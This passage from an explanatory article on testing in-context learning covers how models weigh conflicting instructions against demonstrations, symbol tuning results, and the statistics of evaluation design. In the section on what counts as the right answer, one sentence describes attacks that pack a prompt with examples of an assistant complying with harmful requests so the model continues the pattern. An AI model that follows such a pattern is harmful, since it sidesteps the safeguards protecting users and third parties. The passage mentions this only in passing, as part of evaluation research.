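$$\log\frac{P(t^*)}{P(t)} - r_t(i) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\frac{p(x_n, y_n \mid t^*)}{p(x_n, y_n \mid t)}, \qquad r_t(i) = \log\frac{p(i \mid t)}{p(i \mid t^*)}.$$

The term $r_t(i)$ is the penalty from the misleading instruction. It stays the same regardless of the number of demonstrations, while the sum grows with each one. Suppose the two tasks start out equally probable, the penalty is 6 nats, and each demonstration adds 0.5 nats to the sum. The sum then equals the penalty at 12 demonstrations, and beyond that the examples outweigh the instruction. Copying the instruction into every example does not increase the penalty.

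When each demonstration comes with a different misleading instruction, every new instruction subtracts from the evidence. If a demonstration adds 0.5 nats and its instruction subtracts 0.4, the net gain is 0.1 nats, so evidence accumulates five times more slowly than it would without the instructions. If the instruction subtracts 0.6, the total falls with each added demonstration.

The theory has a difficulty in the very case it addresses. If training never paired the instruction with the task, $p(i \mid t^*)$ is zero and the penalty is infinite, so no number of examples could overcome it. The paper gets a finite penalty by assuming that the score extends smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. The training data can't confirm this assumption about how a model generalises. The guarantee also applies to an idealised predictor, with a separate error term for the real model.

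The paper tests the contrast with Qwen3-235B on a single addition problem, using 1 to 50 worked examples. When every example had a multiplication sign but gave the sum, the probabilities of the correct digits were unstable at first and settled as the number of examples grew. When the sign varied between multiplication, division and subtraction, the probabilities kept fluctuating even after many examples. This fits the theory, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only one problem, and the test measures stability rather than accuracy.

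For flipped labels, the theory implies that an ordinary instruction delays a model from following the demonstrations but can't prevent it indefinitely, provided that the model initially gives the swapped mapping some probability. The delay could be long if later demonstrations count for less, as in Bigelow and colleagues' account. Camassa and Shiller's results mostly agree with the prediction, since models obeyed the instruction less often as examples accumulated. Llama 3.3 is harder to explain, because it still obeyed 95 percent of the time after 50 contradictory examples with fixed answers. Either it gave the instruction very heavy weight, or it did not treat the instruction as evidence to weigh against the examples.

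### Do both lead to the same internal task?

If a model weighed instructions and demonstrations as evidence about one hidden task, we might expect both to produce the same internal representation of that task. Davidson and colleagues looked for this shared representation using the internal signals described earlier, which they call function vectors. Each vector is the sum of the 20 most important attention heads' outputs, averaged over many prompts for a task.

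The heads for instructions and for demonstrations overlapped only partly and were not interchangeable. When Davidson and colleagues recorded the instruction heads on demonstrations, the resulting vectors were still fairly useful. Recording the demonstration heads on instructions usually worked less well. The influence of demonstrations was more concentrated in a few heads than the influence of instructions.

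The instruction vectors worked well on prompts with no examples but poorly on prompts with ten examples whose labels were in scrambled order, so the signal from an instruction is weaker when the prompt contains misleading examples. This comparison only comes close to a conflict between instruction and examples, because scrambled labels, unlike flipped ones, do not show a competing mapping.

In the OLMo-2 models, vectors from demonstrations worked even before instruction tuning, whereas vectors from instructions improved with supervised fine-tuning and again with preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of responses that people or other models rate higher. Camassa and Shiller found a similar effect on behaviour, with preference training raising the obedience of OLMo 3.1 from 4 to 11 percent with fixed answers and from 4 to 22 percent with longer tasks. Both results suggest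 that base models should follow the demonstrations more often in the conflict cells than their instruction-tuned versions do.

Davidson and colleagues studied simple tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and point out that failing to find a common representation doesn't prove none exists. Two partly separate routes could still feed into a single decision later in the model.

### What counts as the right answer

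There is a good case for following the instruction when the examples conflict with it. Only the instruction states what the user wants, and examples can't correct a definition it gives. Wang argues that when a prompt stipulates a meaning, a model should not blend that definition with prior knowledge as if it were uncertain evidence. Safety is another reason to follow the instruction, since some attacks fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and rely on the model to continue the pattern.

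But people make mistakes in instructions and use words in unexpected ways, and examples can show what they meant. In the "revert" case, a model that sticks to its usual reading of the instruction gets the task wrong. Goworek and Dubossarsky give the example of someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. The listener understands that the plan may have changed. Similarly, in one of the Hermes traces that Camassa and Shiller print, the model wrote after 43 French translations that the request for Russian had probably been an error, and it answered in French. Camassa and Shiller count this as a failure to follow the instruction, just like the trace that settled on "USA" and produced "EU", but only the "EU" trace is clearly a malfunction.

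A careful assistant might follow neither the instruction nor the examples and point out that they conflict, but models rarely do this. By a keyword count, Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.92 percent of the replies that settled on one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. *ConInstruct* (2025) got models to acknowledge conflicts and ask for clarification by prompting them to, but they then also asked when nothing conflicted. A tester who wants to credit such replies should therefore count them in the normal-ordinary cell too, where there is no conflict to flag. The test must also allow such replies, and telling the model to return one word discourages them, while comparing label probabilities makes them impossible.

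The choice of target can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 100 flipped prompts that contain an ordinary instruction, and both classify every review correctly.

| Answer | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| The label that the instruction requires | 70 | 20 |
| The label that the demonstrations show | 25 | 65 |
| A reply that points out the conflict | 5 | 15 |

Model C scores 50 points higher than D if the instruction is the target, and D scores 40 points higher than C if the demonstrations are. Camassa and Shiller score the instruction as correct, while the theory in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* defines the right task as the one the demonstrations show, so following the demonstrations over the instruction is a failure in the first and a success in the second. A tester who picks the target after seeing the answers can make either model come out ahead.

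The tester should therefore write down the target answer for each cell before running the test, and publish the counts for every kind of answer so that readers can apply a different target. The tester can also state a priority in the prompt, with a line such as "If the examples disagree with the instruction, follow the examples." Every cell then needs the same line, and the test measures whether a model can follow a stated priority, not which source it follows when the prompt doesn't specify one.

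## Comparing two models, and how much data that takes

A four-cell test can also compare two models. Wei and colleagues designed theirs to evaluate symbol tuning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to make models learn from demonstrations when nothing else in the prompt helps. They ran all four cells on each Flan-PaLM model before and after tuning.

### Training on arbitrary labels

The training prompts came from 22 public classification datasets, with at most 25,000 examples from each. Every prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class, no instruction, and symbols in place of the label words. The symbols came from the pool of about 30,000 set aside for training. A model had to work out from the demonstrations which symbol stood for which class. The 8B and 62B models trained for 4,000 steps and the 540B model for 1,000.

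The table shows the change in average accuracy on the eleven test tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Both cues | Relevant labels only | Instruction only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | −6.3 | −7.3 | +15.8 | +8.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | +1.2 | +0.8 | +14.4 | +9.8 |
| Flan-cont-PaLM-62B | +1.6 | +4.2 | +15.5 | +11.1 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | +2.2 | +1.4 | +9.3 | +5.5 |

After symbol tuning, the 8B model did worse on ordinary full prompts but better on prompts with symbols, so testing only one kind of prompt would give a misleading picture of the effect. The four cells together suggest that the model got better at learning what a symbol stands for and worse at using label words that already had a meaning. The larger models improved with symbols and did no worse with relevant labels.

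All four models gained the most when the prompt had an instruction and irrelevant labels, although no training prompt contained an instruction. They may have understood the instruction but failed to bind the symbols, as suggested earlier for the 8B model.

Wei and colleagues also trained versions on one type of symbol at a time, and the results help explain the 8B model's losses. The last row gives accuracy on flipped labels, scored against the labels shown in the demonstrations.

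| Flan-PaLM-8B | Untuned | Integers | Letter strings | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 63.9 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 60.6 |
| Relevant labels only | 61.6 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 56.6 |
| Instruction only | 42.4 | 54.0 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Neither | 44.2 | 53.5 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| Flipped labels | 26.5 | 33.3 | 34.3 | 54.8 |

All three versions improved by about the same amount with neither cue, but only the one trained on words did worse with relevant labels, and only its flipped-label score rose above 50 percent. Learning to use symbols therefore did not have to weaken the word prior, though training on ordinary words with arbitrary meanings apparently weakened it. The two 62B models followed the same pattern, with flipped-label scores of 31 to 34 percent after training on integers or letter strings and 54 to 60 percent after training on words.

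### Two controls

Any extra training might have changed the scores, so Wei and colleagues continued ordinary instruction tuning on each model for as many steps as symbol tuning had taken. The symbol-tuned model's accuracy minus this control's is the part of the change that extra training alone does not explain.

| Model | Both cues | Relevant labels only | Instruction only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
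| Flan-PaLM-8B | −2.3 | −7.0 | +13.8 | +7.2 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | +2.0 | −1.0 | +6.4 | +4.1 |

Nearly a third of the 540B model's 9.3-point gain also appeared with ordinary tuning, as did most of the 8B model's loss on full prompts. Almost none of the 8B model's loss on prompts with relevant labels and no instruction appeared with ordinary tuning. Wei and colleagues' summary of this control omits the two settings with relevant labels, but their per-task results include them.

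For the second control, they drew a new random symbol for every demonstration, so the training prompts had no mapping to learn. They skipped the 540B model to save compute. With irrelevant labels, the other three models did no better than they did without symbol tuning, and sometimes did worse, so seeing random symbols in place of labels was not enough to produce the gains.

This control removes more than the mapping. In ordinary symbol tuning, the right answer is nearly always a symbol that appears in the prompt, and a model can learn to choose among those symbols without learning what they mean. That alone would turn some invalid answers into correct guesses. With a new symbol for every demonstration, a model can't learn to do this either. Shuffling each prompt's own symbols among its demonstrations would be a closer control. But guessing among the prompt's symbols can't explain scores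 far above chance. With an instruction and irrelevant labels, Flan-cont-PaLM-62B rose from 32 to 82 percent on the subjectivity task, where guessing gives 50.

### Why 54.7 percent is not evidence of following

Flan-PaLM-540B scored an average of 20.7 percent on the six two-class tasks with flipped labels. It scored 54.7 percent after symbol tuning and 19.2 percent after continued instruction tuning.

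Perfect following would score below 100 here because the model misclassifies some items. With normal demonstrations and no instruction, it averaged 84.5 percent on these six tasks before symbol tuning and 86.3 after. Perfect following would therefore score about 86, and always keeping to the ordinary meanings would score about 14. If all its answers were valid, the model went from 0.08 to 0.56 on the measure $f$ used earlier, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

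The rise of 34 points is far too large to be noise, so symbol tuning made the models rely much less on the ordinary meanings of the label words. It is less clear what they relied on instead. A model that scored 90 percent on three tasks by following the flipped mapping, and 20 percent on the other three by following the ordinary meanings, would average 55 percent. A model that guessed on all six would average nearly the same. Wei and colleagues name three tasks (court rulings, subjectivity and complaints) on which symbol-tuned models did much better than guessing, which suggests that the models followed the flipped mapping on some tasks but not others. They also concede that the averages are not significantly better than guessing.

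### How much of a difference is chance

The 704 test items are a small sample of the tweets, clauses and sentences the tasks could have used, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Claims about what a model can do are usually about the larger population, so they need wider intervals.

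For a task with $n$ independent items and accuracy $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 50 items, this is 7.1 points at 50 percent accuracy and 6.5 at 70 percent. Five of the eleven tasks have only 50 items. For the average over all tasks, the errors partly cancel:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{11}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{11} \frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{n_t}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

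if accuracy is near 70 percent on every task. A difference between two cells contains the noise of both, so its standard error is $1.8\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.5 points. The interaction combines four cells and has a standard error of about 3.6. All this treats the cells as independent, which is too pessimistic for reasons that come shortly.

A difference of about two standard errors is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The table applies this to some of the published results.

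| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, symbol tuning, instruction only | +15.8 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 540B, symbol tuning, instruction only | +9.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 8B, symbol tuning, neither cue | +8.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 8B, symbol tuning, relevant labels only | −7.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 8B, symbol tuning, both cues | −6.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 540B, symbol tuning, neither cue | +5.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
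| 540B, symbol tuning, both cues | +2.2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 540B, symbol tuning, relevant labels only | +1.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Tuned 8B minus untuned 62B, instruction only | +1.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 540B before tuning, interaction | −7.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 8B before tuning, interaction | +4.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

The large gains with symbols are clearly more than noise, but the 540B model's small gains with relevant labels may not be. The tuned 8B model's lead over the untuned 62B model with irrelevant labels, which Wei and colleagues call striking, may also be noise. The evidence supports saying that the smaller model did about as well, which is still impressive.

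On a single 50-item task, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 10 points. The instruction raised the 540B model's score by 32 points on court rulings, which is well beyond that error, but by only 4 points, or two answers, on unfair terms of service.

Comparing the interactions of two models takes even more data, because the comparison involves eight cells and has a standard error of about 5 points. The 540B model's measured interaction was −7.8 before symbol tuning and −10.8 after. That 3-point difference is smaller than the standard error, so we can't tell whether symbol tuning changed the interaction.

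### Pairing the items

Some reviews are easy in every cell and some are hard in every cell. If all four cells use the same items, an unusually easy sample raises all four scores, and the differences between them hardly move. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B},$$

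where $r$ is the correlation between the scores of $A$ and $B$ on the same items. Miller applies this to two models, but it works just as well for two cells. With $r = 0.5$, the standard error of a difference falls from 2.5 to 1.8 points. If every pair of cells has this correlation, that of the interaction falls from 3.6 to 2.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and arrived at a rule of thumb that fits these figures: a paired difference is usually about as noisy as one model's score.

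A tester with the item records does not have to estimate any correlations. For each item $i$, with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong in each cell, compute

$$d_i = (s_{i,\text{both}} - s_{i,\text{lab}}) - (s_{i,\text{ins}} - s_{i,\text{none}}).$$

The average of $d_i$ is the interaction, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. When tasks have different numbers of items, the tester calculates both within each task and then combines the tasks with equal weights.

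Wei and colleagues published only accuracies, but their eleven tasks allow a rough check. Nine of the tasks used every available item, so their cells must have shared items. For the 540B model before tuning, the interaction was negative on nine tasks, zero on one and positive on one. Its standard deviation across tasks was 8.6 points, so the average has a standard error of 2.6, close to the paired figure. On this estimate, the average interaction of −7.8 points is three standard errors from zero. More precise measurement would not resolve the doubts about ceilings and scales.

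### Averages that hide changed answers

The paired records also show how many answers changed. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on 700 items both with and without an instruction. The instruction may have corrected 20 answers and spoiled 20, or corrected 100 and spoiled 100. Accuracy is unchanged either way, but the model is far more sensitive to the instruction in the second case, and the standard error of the accuracy difference is 2.0 points instead of 0.9.

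This happens with current models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put random strings of letters, about 10,000 tokens long, in front of benchmark questions. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four datasets, using ten different strings. For each question, they collected 20 answers without the strings and 20 with them. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, did not change. But its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points, and on the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by 19.7 points. These figures exclude estimated sampling noise.

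The correction is necessary because random changes in individual answers don't cancel out when their signs are ignored. Even if the strings had no effect, two batches of 20 answers would differ a little, and picking out the worst tenth would make that difference look like harm. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of this chance effect by resampling the answers given without the strings. In a four-cell test where the model samples its answers, a tester can do something similar by running each cell twice with the same prompts and counting how many answers change.

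Which questions changed depended almost entirely on the model, and the correlation between models was 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Even strings of 10 tokens, about the length of an instruction, had some effect. So when a tester adds an instruction, some answers may change because of the extra text, whatever it says, which is a good reason to run the optional cells with no opening sentence. Reasoning before answering cut GPT-4.1's average change from 4.3 to 1.3 points. These were ordinary benchmark questions without demonstrations, so the effects may differ in size in few-shot classification.

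### More items do not fix a narrow choice of tasks

Standard errors computed over items show how much the results might vary with other items from the same eleven tasks. A claim that symbol tuning helps models learn from demonstrations also covers other tasks, so the spread of results across tasks is a better guide to how well it generalizes. The table gives the average change for each cell, with its standard error across the eleven tasks in brackets.

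| Model and cell | Change from the untuned model | Difference from the control |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, both cues | −6.3 (2.5) | −2.3 (2.7) |
| 8B, relevant labels only | −7.3 (3.0) | −7.0 (2.8) |
| 8B, instruction only | +15.8 (2.9) | +13.8 (2.8) |
| 8B, neither | +8.6 (3.8) | +7.2 (3.9) |
| 540B, both cues | +2.2 (1.7) | +2.0 (1.6) |
| 540B, relevant labels only | +1.4 (1.5) | −1.0 (1.9) |
| 540B, instruction only | +9.3 (3.4) | +6.4 (2.9) |
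| 540B, neither | +5.5 (4.5) | +4.1 (4.5) |

With only eleven tasks, a difference must be about 2.2 standard errors from zero to count as significant. Compared with the control, the 8B model's gain with an instruction and irrelevant labels is well above that threshold, and its loss with relevant labels alone is also significant. The 540B model's gain of 6.4 points is just short of significance.

The 540B model's 5.5-point gain with neither cue looked significant when only item noise was counted, but it is little more than one standard error once variation between tasks is included. Symbol tuning raised that model's score by 30 points on Twitter complaints and 28 on court rulings, but lowered it by 17 on subjectivity and 12 on stance towards Hillary Clinton. Item noise alone would give these changes a standard deviation of about 8 points across tasks. The observed standard deviation is 15,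 so the effect seems to depend on the task. Testing more items from the same eleven tasks would measure this variation more precisely but would not reduce it.

Scores also vary by chance during training. When Wei and colleagues continued instruction tuning on the 8B model, its MMLU score fell from 49.5 to 47.2 percent after 1,000 steps and returned to 49.0 after another 1,000. This doesn't matter when comparing two particular models, but a claim about a training method should rest on several training runs. The choice of checkpoint can also affect the comparison. Wei and colleagues report the 540B model after 1,000 steps of symbol tuning, and with more steps it did worse in all four cells on the same eleven tasks. If they chose the checkpoint for that reason, its scores are somewhat too high.

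### Wordings, symbols and demonstrations

One instruction is a sample of one. If $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the instruction's effect across reasonable wordings, a test with $N$ items and $V$ wordings has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{V},$$

leaving out smaller terms for items that respond differently to different wordings. Suppose that $\sigma_w$ is 3 points and that the items contribute a standard error of 1.8. With one wording, the total is 3.5 points. Ten times as many items reduce it only to 3.1, whereas five wordings with the original items reduce it to 2.2.

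The experiments of Weber and colleagues show why relying on a single set-up is risky. They ran all their combinations on the same 600 inference items, and the accuracy of the large models ranged from below chance to 67 percent, while item noise at that sample size is only about 2 points. This range exaggerates the spread among sensible wordings, because they had picked some of the best and worst instructions from a collection of 15. But they also found two groups of instructions that had similar accuracy and produced very different answers, which a tester who chose wordings by accuracy alone would miss. The wording also interacted with many other factors, so finding the best instruction in one cell and reusing it in the others could create an interaction that another wording would not show.

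Newer studies disagree about how much wording matters. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reworded benchmark questions and altered their characters without changing their meaning, and a single change altered the ranking of models in 63 percent of cases. Typos and added characters caused much of the harm, while paraphrases had a milder effect. Averaged over six benchmarks, the largest drop from paraphrasing was at most 1.2 points for seven of the eight models, but 5.7 points for GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may be easier for other models than human rewording.

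In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found even less sensitivity to prompt wording on MMLU. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance of the average. But ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small on a safety benchmark and a task of rating political ideology. On the safety benchmark, most of the missing variance came from the choice of model to judge the answers. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything likely to matter, then spending the budget on whatever varies most.

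The choice of symbols may need less attention. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) replaced the labels with ordinary words such as "river", "stone" and "cloud", and which word replaced which label made no significant difference. But the paper used only one short list of neutral words, without the associations that Pan and colleagues found for "0".

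Repeating each item with new demonstrations also reduces noise. In an example Miller works through, answering every question twice instead of once lowers the variance by a third, and answering it four times lowers it by half. The gain levels off because the questions still differ in difficulty. Answers to the same item are not independent, so a tester with 700 items and five sets of demonstrations should average the five scores for each item and then compute the standard error over the 700 averages, not over 3,500 separate scores. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, just to make the results steadier, because this can change the average score and make scores differ more between questions.

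### Comparing scores from different papers

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* reran the same eleven tasks with Google's open Gemma-2 models. With demonstrations alone, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 82.5 percent, which the paper compares with 82.2 percent for Flan-PaLM-540B. The Gemma model appears to perform as well at a twentieth of the size.

The two scores were obtained under different conditions. Flan-PaLM scored 82.2 with an instruction, but the Gemma prompts had none, so comparing the two makes Gemma look worse than it should. Flan-PaLM's score without an instruction is 77.4. The Gemma score is also the best result from six different numbers of demonstrations, up to 20 in total, whereas Flan-PaLM always had four per class. This second difference makes Gemma look better than it should. Only running both models on the same prompts would show which is ahead.

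### A minimum design

The number of items depends on the smallest effect that the tester wants to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of finding an interaction of size $\delta$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, a test needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2 \times 4p(1-p)(1-r)$$

items, each run in all four cells. With $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.5$, this comes to about 1,320 items for an interaction of 5 points and 330 for one of 10 points. A simple difference between two cells takes half as many. Without pairing, all these numbers double. Comparing the interactions of two models also takes up to twice as many items.

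A reasonable minimum is therefore 1,500 new items, 100 for each of 15 tasks. The tester writes five instructions for each task, each with a neutral sentence of the same length, and prepares 20 pairs of symbols (or sets of three, for tasks with three classes). Each item gets a random instruction, a random set of symbols in random order and its own balanced demonstrations, and keeps them in all four cells. Doing this twice for every item takes 12,000 short prompts per model. Covering all the wordings and symbols adds no prompts, because they vary between items. A single task still has a standard error of 4 to 5 points in each cell, so small differences on one task are weak evidence.

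With the four accuracies, the tester should report:

- **Items:** how many there are per task and per class, where they came from, and whether the models could have seen them in training.
- **Demonstrations:** how many each prompt has, how the tester drew them, and whether all four cells share them.
- **Symbols:** the full list, the rule for assigning them to classes, and the number of draws per item.
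- **Wordings:** the exact text of every instruction and neutral sentence, with the instruction's effect under each wording as well as the average.
- **Intervals:** a 95 percent interval for each gain and for the interaction, computed from paired items, with a note on whether it also covers variation between tasks and wordings.
- **Changed answers:** for each pair of cells, how many items went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.
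- **Invalid answers:** their number in every cell, counted as wrong in the main score. Krishna Kumar excluded outputs that matched no label, and nobody can recompute such scores over all the items without knowing how many there were.
- **Raw outputs:** the model's full answer to every prompt.
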